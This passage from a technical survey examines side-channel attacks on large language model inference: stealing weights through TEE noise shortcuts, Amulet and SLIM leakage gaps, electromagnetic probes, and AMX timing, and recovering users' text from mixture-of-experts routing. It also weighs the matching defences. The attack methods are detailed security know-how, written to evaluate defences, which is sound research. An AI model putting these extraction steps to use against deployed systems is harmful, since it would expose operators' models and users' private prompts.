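Designers can also hide the data that the TEE sends to the GPU by adding random noise. The TEE then has to subtract the noise's effect from the result. For LLaMA-3 8B, calculating that effect for fresh noise takes more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over 2 seconds per token.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) examines a common shortcut. The TEE prepares a small stock of noise vectors and their effects in advance, then adds them in new random proportions each time. With ten vectors, the calculation takes 0.23 milliseconds instead of 70.

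The TEE combines the same stock of noise vectors each time, using new random coefficients. If the stock held only the vector (1, 2), the TEE would hide a pair (a, b) by adding a random multiple α of that vector, giving (a + α, b + 2α). Doubling the first number and subtracting the second gives 2a − b whatever α is, so the noise never hides that combination. A stock of ten vectors hides more, but LLaMA-3 8B has 14,336 numbers at the point where the TEE adds the noise, so 14,326 independent combinations stay exposed. Once an attacker has seen enough noise samples to identify the ten directions, they can remove the noise from every later observation.

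In simulations, Saini and colleagues used this weakness to recover the secret ordering in a layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about 6 minutes. For a model with 405 billion weights, recovery took about 101 minutes per layer. The rebuilt 8B model scored the same as the original on a mathematics test and ran at 240 tokens a second instead of 18, because it no longer used the TEE. The attack doesn't require a related public model, but the attacker has to choose the inputs to the TEE, which a passive probe cannot do.

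The success rate jumped from zero to 100% once the attacker had as many samples as there were vectors in the stock. A larger stock only made the attack take proportionally longer. Using a random subset of the stock each time increased the number of samples the attacker needed but didn't stop the attack.

An operator who re-randomises a model's weights could take the same shortcut by preparing 100 transformed versions and cycling through them. However, an attacker who can tell the versions apart can add up measurements of each one over many cycles. The interval condition then applies to the total time each version spends in use, so the attacker needs only about 100 times as much work as if the weights never changed. The operator needs new random numbers for every version and should not build new versions by combining a few stored ones.

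### Fresh mixing for each batch

Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, use fresh mixing for a different purpose, protecting users' prompts from a cloud provider. They assume that the model's weights are public. Their TEE is a protected data-centre GPU, which passes some of its matrix multiplications to cheaper, unprotected GPUs.

Let H be a matrix with one row of activations for each token in a batch. The TEE draws a new invertible matrix A, sends AH to the unprotected GPU and receives (AH)W. It then multiplies the result by A⁻¹:

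A⁻¹((AH)W) = HW

For example, with two tokens, H = [[1, 2], [3, 1]] and A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the GPU receives AH = [[4, 3], [3, 1]]. For a neuron with weights (1, 1), the GPU returns 7 and 4. The TEE subtracts the second result from the first to get 3 and keeps the 4, which gives the correct totals for the two tokens.

If A is a rotation, it preserves some relationships between the activations, so Belikov and Fedotov add random rows to obscure those relationships. In tests without enough added noise, a standard signal-separation method recovered some rows almost perfectly, with cosine similarities of 0.97–0.99 for the best 5%. When random rows made up 5% of the batch and were ten times as large as the real ones, the similarity for the best 5% fell below 0.28. Mixing added about 20–30% to the running time in a controlled test on Llama-2 7B. In a prototype that used separate machines, copying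 the data took much longer than mixing it.

Belikov and Fedotov argue that an attacker gains nothing by collecting many batches, since each batch has its own A. This depends on the activations being unrelated from one batch to the next. Weights stay the same across batches, so the argument doesn't extend to re-randomising them.

GELO does not hide the weights, but a similar method could make a correlation attack on secret weights harder. If a protected chip mixed the activations before they were multiplied by the weights, the attacker would no longer know the inputs to that multiplication. The chip could still leak the weights when loading them from memory.

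### Keeping the data masked through many layers

Returning to the TEE after every layer takes time. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, instead let the data stay masked throughout the network, so that the GPU needs the TEE only at the beginning and end of each inference. The TEE replaces the weight matrix of layer i with:

W̃ᵢ = Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢQᵢ

Each Q is a random invertible matrix. The Qᵢ on the right of one layer cancels with the Qᵢ⁻¹ on the left of the next, as in a functional invariant. The TEE masks the weights once and reuses the same Q matrices, but adds fresh masks to the data for every inference.

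Activation functions would normally prevent the masks from cancelling. Amulet avoids this by converting the mask into a random ordering and hiding the real totals among scaled copies of themselves. The GPU then applies the activation function to all of them, and further masked matrices extract the right results. These extra steps increased the size of ResNet-152, an image classifier, from 223 to 677 megabytes.

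Mao and colleagues present proofs that the masked data contains no information about the original weights or the totals entering the activation functions. Their proof for the weights assumes that the masks can make every matrix equally likely. As with random scaling, no choice of masks can do this for ordinary numbers. If every weight in a layer were 1,000 times as large, the masked weights would also be 1,000 times as large on average, because the TEE would still draw the masks from the same range.

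Amulet's equations show a second gap in the attention layers. Because these layers add their output back to the residual stream, their input and output must use the same mask N. Multiplying a head's masked value matrix by its masked output matrix gives N⁻¹(W_V W_O)N, which has the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) as W_V W_O in the original model. An attacker can calculate this one exact number about the original model for each head, and can get more from the eigenvalues.

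The proof for activation functions has a similar problem. For GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that many transformers use, Amulet has to include one unscaled copy of every total. The attacker therefore sees all the true totals, mixed in random order with the scaled copies. This may still be hard to exploit, but it gives the attacker some information.

*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, ICML 2026) also passes transformed data through several layers before returning to the TEE. It mixes weights with Householder matrices, which reflect vectors, and then reorders the weights. Each reflection acts on a small block, so the TEE can apply it with little computation. Reflections and reorderings preserve lengths and angles, so if the scheme uses nothing else, every weight matrix keeps its singular values, the amounts by which it stretches vectors in different directions. An attacker could compare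 these with the singular values of public models.

The table compares the four schemes. Their speeds come from different baselines, so the figures cannot be ranked.

| Scheme | What it hides from the GPU | Argument for its security | Work left to the TEE | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArrowCloak | Weights | Resemblance to learning with errors; Collapse has since broken it | Removing masks and applying activation functions at every layer | 1.4–1.5 times as long as sending the GPU unprotected weights |
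| GELO | Activations only | Many different originals fit each mixed batch; its designers offer no cryptographic proof | Mixing, unmixing and most of the model | 20–30% longer, without the delays of a remote connection |
| Amulet | Weights and activations | Proofs of zero leakage, with the gaps described above | Preparing masks, masking the input and unmasking the output | 2.8–4.8 times as long as an unprotected GPU |
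| SLIM | Weights | Its designers report "robust security guarantees" | Light masking, with fewer exchanges | Up to 13.8 times as fast as earlier schemes |

### What carries over to power and electromagnetic attacks

A transformation that hides the weights from someone reading the GPU's memory exactly would also hide them from someone whose probe picks up the same data with noise. One that fails against exact readings may still work against noisy ones. ArrowMatch and Collapse show that the defences they target fail against exact readings, but a power or electromagnetic attacker would first have to obtain usable readings.

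By the earlier estimate, an attacker can match a neuron with 4,096 weights to an exact reference even when the noise is ten times the size of a weight. Reaching that noise level takes a hundredth of the measurements needed to reduce the noise to the size of a weight. An operator who relied on reordering would therefore have to reorder about 100 times as often if a closely related model were public.

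Noise protects the secret part of such a model much better. Wang, Dong and colleagues found that further training moved a neuron's direction by only about 2.4% of its length on average. Reducing the noise to the size of that change takes about 1,800 times as many measurements as reducing it to the size of the weights. An attacker who needed 17 minutes to reach the size of the weights, as in the earlier example, would need about 20 days to reach the size of the change.

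Re-randomising the model during those 20 days would not necessarily force the attacker to start again. If each version lasts long enough for the attacker to match it to the public model, they can convert the measurements of that version to the original coordinates and combine them with the others. The attack may also need fewer measurements if the company used LoRA, since the difference between its model and the public one then contains far fewer independent numbers.

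Leakage from the TEE helps the attacker. Zhou and colleagues, Saini and colleagues, and Belikov and Fedotov all exclude side-channel attacks on the TEE, and Mao and colleagues leave them to other defences. Yet the TEE handles the secrets that would undo the transformation, often at every layer for every token. ArrowCloak's TEE reuses the same vector v and the same scale factors until the key changes, which gives an attacker many measurements of the same secrets. The attacker would have far fewer numbers to recover than the model contains.

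Some newer data-centre GPUs can act as TEEs and run a whole model themselves. This protects the weights against software that tries to read them, but the GPU's arithmetic units still multiply by the real weights. Their power draw and electromagnetic emissions therefore depend on those weights, unless the operator also transforms or masks the weights.

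## What the transformations leave visible

Output-preserving transformations change the numbers in a model's matrices but not the matrices' shapes. The gate in LLaMA-2 7B has 11,008 rows of 4,096 weights before and after an operator reorders, rescales or rotates it. The layers also run in the same sequence, so the chip performs the same number of multiplications and moves the same amount of data. Many side channels reveal these quantities or depend on the model's run-time choices, and most transformations change neither.

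### The shape of the computation

In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) placed an electromagnetic probe under the circuit board of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The recorded trace has one long block while the model processes the prompt, then a shorter block for each token it generates. Within each shorter block, an observer can see the embedding lookup, the 16 transformer layers, the final normalisation and the last matrix multiplication, which gives a score to each of 128,256 possible tokens.

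With any of the transformations, the final matrix would still have about 263 million entries, and the processor would still need about 22.5 milliseconds to work through them. An observer could count the layers, estimate their sizes from their durations, and probably recognise which public model the device was running. The lengths of the prompt and the answer would also stay visible. On a GPU, a large multiplication usually takes longer when more tokens are processed together, so its duration reveals something about the batch size.

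This information helps a weight thief, because the extraction attacks described earlier assume the attacker already knows the architecture. Re-randomisation could even add a useful signal, because rewriting every weight causes a burst of memory traffic. An observer could probably use these bursts to tell when each version begins and sort the traces by version.

An operator can disguise a layer's size by adding dummy neurons whose outgoing weights are all zero. Widening the gated layers of LLaMA-2 7B from 11,008 to 12,288 neurons would increase their arithmetic by about 12% and leave the output unchanged. An observer would still learn the number of layers and an upper limit on their real size.

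### Which experts a token uses

Mixture-of-experts models have a leak that dense models lack. In each layer, a small matrix called the router scores the experts for the current token, and the experts with the highest scores run. Since the scores depend on the text, an observer who sees which experts run learns something about what the user wrote.

In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed these choices with a program running on the same machine as the model. Two of their methods monitor a CPU's cache and memory pages, and the other two use a GPU's performance counters and its cache of memory addresses. The program can detect which experts process each token of the answer, but only how many of the prompt's tokens each expert handles.

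Ding and colleagues mainly targeted DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which chooses 6 of 64 experts in each of 26 layers. Prompts about the common cold and haemophilia produced significantly different loads on 353 of the 1,664 experts, while prompts about liver cancer and colon cancer differed on only 85. They inferred private details from health records with 99.8% success and reconstructed the model's answers with 92.8% success. Their attack on prompts did much worse when the text did not follow the template it had learned.

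In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) measured how much text an attacker could recover from knowing only which experts a model chose. They ran 100 million tokens of web text through gpt-oss-20b, an open model that chooses 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, and trained a second network to predict the text from those choices. On new passages of 32 tokens, the second network identified 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler network that looked at each token separately identified 63.1%.

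The expert choices contain far more information than an attacker needs to identify a token. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, so each layer's choice can carry about 15 bits, and 24 layers can carry 363 bits. The model uses some combinations more often than others, which Nuriyev and Kulp estimate lowers the limit to about 206 bits. Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp gave their attacker perfect readings from all 24 layers, which a physical probe would be unlikely to provide. Adding random errors to the readings reduced the attack's accuracy but did not eliminate the leak.

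Most transformations don't affect routing. Rotating the residual stream changes the router's weights and its input together, so each expert's score stays the same. Reordering or rescaling the neurons inside an expert doesn't change the router.

The operator can also relabel the experts by moving them to new positions and reordering the router's rows to match. An attacker whose decoder expects the old positions would then get nonsense. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest relabelling the experts periodically but did not test it.

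Relabelling hides which expert is in which position, but not how often the model uses each expert or combination of experts. Suppose experts A and B, in positions 1 and 2, run together for 60% of tokens. If the operator moves A to position 3 and B to position 1, the experts in positions 1 and 3 will run together for 60% of tokens. An attacker who knows the usual pattern can work out the new positions, much as codebreakers use letter frequencies to solve a substitution cipher. Nuriyev and Kulp mention frequency analysis as a way to identify experts when each runs on a different machine.

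A standard formula from cryptography gives a rough estimate of how much text an attacker needs to work out the secret labels, by dividing the size of the secret by the redundancy in each token. Specifying an order for 32 experts takes about 118 bits, so separate orders for 24 layers take about 2,800 bits. Each token's choices could carry 363 bits but carry at most 206, which leaves at least 157 bits of redundancy. An attacker with perfect readings, full knowledge of the usual pattern and unlimited computing power could therefore work out the labels after about 18 tokens. A practical attack would need many more, but even 18,000 tokens would take 18 seconds at 1,000 tokens a second, well within a 60-second interval.

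If an attacker can also send prompts, an easier method is to send the same prompt to every version and note which tokens each position handles. If the model used its experts evenly and independently, a 50-token prompt would almost always give every expert in a layer its own pattern of tokens, which the attacker could match between versions. Real models use some experts rarely, so the attacker would need a longer or better-chosen prompt.

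Relabelling also requires moving a lot of data, because experts usually hold most of the model's weights. Even without relabelling, a busy service has some protection, because an observer may see only the combined load on each expert when the chip generates answers for many users at once. Ding and colleagues likewise saw only the combined load while the model processed a prompt.

### Tokens and prompts

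Alhalawani and colleagues also tried to read the text itself from the Raspberry Pi's emissions. They collected about 2,400 traces for each of 50 health and privacy words, such as "cancer" and "depression", and trained networks to recognise the words from the final matrix multiplication. They used the results to reconstruct the prompt.

| What the attacker tries to recover | Result |
|---|---|
| Which of the 50 words the model generated | Correct for 97.2% of traces |
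| One of the same words, chosen from the whole vocabulary | Correct for 94.3% of traces |
| A word that was absent from the training traces | Among the top 100 candidates for 67% of traces, but never in the top five |
| The user's prompt | Reconstruction contains the right keyword for 88.7% of traces |

The prompt result comes from a narrow test. Every prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by one keyword, so the attack recovered one unknown word in a known type of request. The researchers also fixed the processor's speed and used an electronic trigger to mark the start of the calculation. They expect an attacker could replace the trigger with pattern matching.

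A rotation changes every product and partial sum in the final multiplication, so a network trained on one version of the weights would probably not work on another. Alhalawani and colleagues traced most of the leakage to the middle of this step, where the processor calculates those products. Hiding one small patch of the signal there reduced the classifier's accuracy to almost zero.

The token scores must stay the same because the model uses them to choose the next token. An attacker could train on their own device with thousands of random rotations, so that their network learns to ignore the partial sums and rely on the scores. On the Raspberry Pi, the end of the step, where the processor converts integer results into ordinary numbers, carried much less information about the token. This is encouraging for rotation, but nobody seems to have tested either the defence or the adapted attack.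 Alhalawani and colleagues suggest randomising the order of the calculations or masking the values, but they did not test either.

The chosen token leaks again at the next step, when the processor looks it up in the embedding table. A rotation changes the numbers in each row of the table but not the row's location. Alhalawani and colleagues cite a cache attack by Adiletta and Sunar that monitored these lookups and recovered up to 40% of English text. An operator could also reorder the vocabulary, but would then need a table to translate between old and new token numbers, and reading that table could leak the token in the same way.

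Recovering other users' tokens would also help a thief extract the weights, at least for a model whose embedding table is public, because it would give the thief more of the known inputs that a correlation attack needs.

### Zeros and idle time on Intel's matrix unit

Many recent Intel server processors include AMX, a unit for multiplying matrices. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found that AMX runs faster when more of the numbers are zero. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications averaged 54,005 clock cycles with no zeros, 45,953 when half the numbers were zero and 38,747 when all were. They suspect that the unit skips some of the work for zeros.

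They used this to find which of 64 weights in a single-layer network were zero, by timing the network's responses. The attacker sends a random input in which some entries are zero, then sends a second input with the zeros and non-zeros swapped. The slower of the two probably has more non-zero entries that meet non-zero weights. The attacker keeps two scores for each input position and, after each pair, adds a point to the position's non-zero score if its entry in the slower input was non-zero, or to its zero score if the entry was zero. After many rounds, the two scores are about equal if the position's weight is zero, and the non-zero score is clearly higher if it is not. The attack identified all 64 correctly after 50 minutes.

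Reordering the weights would not slow this attack, even if the operator chose a new order for every inference. For example, the weights (0, 3, 5, 0) and the input (2, 0, 1, 0) give one non-zero product, 5·1. Reordering them together might give (5, 0, 0, 3) and (1, 2, 0, 0), which still give one. If the time depends only on the number of non-zero products, as the attack assumes, the attacker gets the same measurements and still knows which original input produced each one. Scaling does not hide zeros either.

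A dense rotation generally removes the zeros from the weights. Rotating the weights (0, 5) by 45 degrees gives about (−3.54, 3.54), and a rotation of width 4,096 leaves almost no exact zeros unless a whole row was zero. In a quantised model, rounding creates new zeros, but these change with the rotation and reveal little about the original ones. However, engineers often set weights to zero to save time or memory, and a rotation loses that saving.

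THOR poses a limited threat to large models. At the reported speed, checking every weight in LLaMA-2 7B would take about 10,000 years and would reveal only which weights are zero. The timing difference was also significant mainly when AMX had been idle, and a busy server would keep it active. Dizani and colleagues propose keeping AMX active at all times, which raised power consumption by 2.6% to 12.3%.

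AMX's timing also reveals how recently it was used. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues found that AMX powers down in stages when idle. A multiplication takes about 50 cycles if the unit is active and about 20,000 if it has been idle for long enough. They ruled out the values being multiplied as the cause of these delays, so this effect is separate from the one in THOR. Anyone testing whether AMX leaks information about the weights would have to control for how recently the unit ran.

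An attacker who shares a processor core with the model can learn whether it has just used AMX by timing one multiplication of their own. Kalyanapu and colleagues tested this on a model with two experts, one with 24 layers and the other with 10 to 22. They identified which expert was used every time when the two differed by at least eight layers, and 82% of the time when they differed by four. When the difference was two layers, they did no better than guessing.

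The attacker recognises each expert by how long it runs, so relabelling the experts would not help. None of the transformations changes an expert's depth. Models whose experts are all the same size would avoid this leak.

### Branches inside activation functions

The code for an activation function may take different paths for different inputs. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses these paths to extract weights from SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment. The attacker controls the operating system, interrupts the protected program after every instruction, and records which memory page it uses. This gives an exact count of the instructions for each neuron.

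In the attacked library, the exponential function returns early when its input is above about 88.72, because the result would be too large to store. The attacker raises an input to a neuron until the instruction count changes. If the neuron has one input, no bias and an unknown weight, and the count changes at an input of 3.2164, the weight must be 88.72 divided by 3.2164, or about 27.6. A neuron with 11 inputs and a bias has 12 unknowns, so the attacker finds 12 such points and solves the 12 equations they give.

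Spielman and colleagues recovered all 1,200 weights and biases in the first layer of a small network that predicts medical costs. With about 20 queries per parameter, their average error was below 1%. Deeper layers were harder to recover because the attacker could not always push the earlier layers' outputs far enough to reach a threshold. In a second network, they obtained only partial information about the second layer.

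The published attack follows one neuron at a time and relies on the program processing the neurons in a fixed order. Changing the order for every run would break it, because the neuron in any given position would keep changing. However, the attacker sees the state of every neuron in every run, so they could instead count how many have passed the threshold. The table shows two neurons without biases, A with weights 2 and 4 and B with weights 5 and 3.

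| What the attacker raises | Neuron A passes the threshold at | Neuron B passes the threshold at |
|---|---|---|
| The first input | 44.4 | 17.7 |
| The second input | 22.2 | 29.6 |
| Both inputs equally | 14.8 | 11.1 |

With random ordering, the attacker gets the two numbers in each row but not which neuron each belongs to. The first row gives weights of 2 and 5 for the first input, and the second gives 4 and 3 for the second input. The third row rules out pairing 2 with 3 and 5 with 4, which would give thresholds of 17.7 and 9.9. The attacker therefore recovers both neurons, and doesn't need their original order to steal the model. Matching the weights in a layer with 100 neurons would take more queries, but a fresh permutation seems more likely to slow the attack than to stop it. Spielman and colleagues did not test a fresh permutation.

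Rotation does not help, because it leaves the total entering the activation function unchanged. Rescaling cannot be applied to neurons that use the exponential function. It can be applied with ReLU, but the program's path depends only on the sign of the total, and multiplying by a positive factor does not change that sign.

The direct solution is to write activation functions that follow the same path for every input. Spielman and colleagues found that the safety of existing code was often accidental. In one library, ReLU had an input-dependent branch when compiler optimisation was off, but not when the compiler optimised for size.

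### Changing the schedule

Compilers can also change the larger patterns that weight transformations leave alone. To multiply a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a compiler can divide it into 1,024 tiles of 128 × 128 or 256 tiles of 256 × 256. It can also process the tiles in a different order, or combine a multiplication with the activation function that follows it, so that the chip never writes the intermediate results to memory. These choices change the bursts of activity and the memory traffic without changing the weights.

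Mindgard's compiler experiment used changes of this kind and reduced the success of the DeepSniffer attack by up to 43%. The result supports compilation as a partial defence against someone trying to identify a model's layers. Rotating or reordering the weights would barely affect such an attack. An attacker who trained on recordings of optimised models might regain some of the lost accuracy. The compiler also cannot remove the arithmetic that a layer requires, so the total work still gives some indication of the layer's size.

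Optimisation normally makes a model faster, so this protection need not slow it down. A moving-target version would need many different schedules, and the slower ones would increase the running time. An operator could instead prepare a few fast schedules and switch between them at random. Varying the schedule would also hinder a correlation attack, much as shuffling does. But with only a few schedules, an attacker could learn to recognise each one and sort the traces by schedule.

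Ding and colleagues suggest a similar change for mixture-of-experts models, in which the processor runs the experts in a random order. This doesn't move any weights, so the operator could choose a new order for every layer and token, much more often than relabelling allows. An observer who identifies experts by their place in the sequence would lose track of them, but one who can see which region of memory or which GPU is active would still recognise them.
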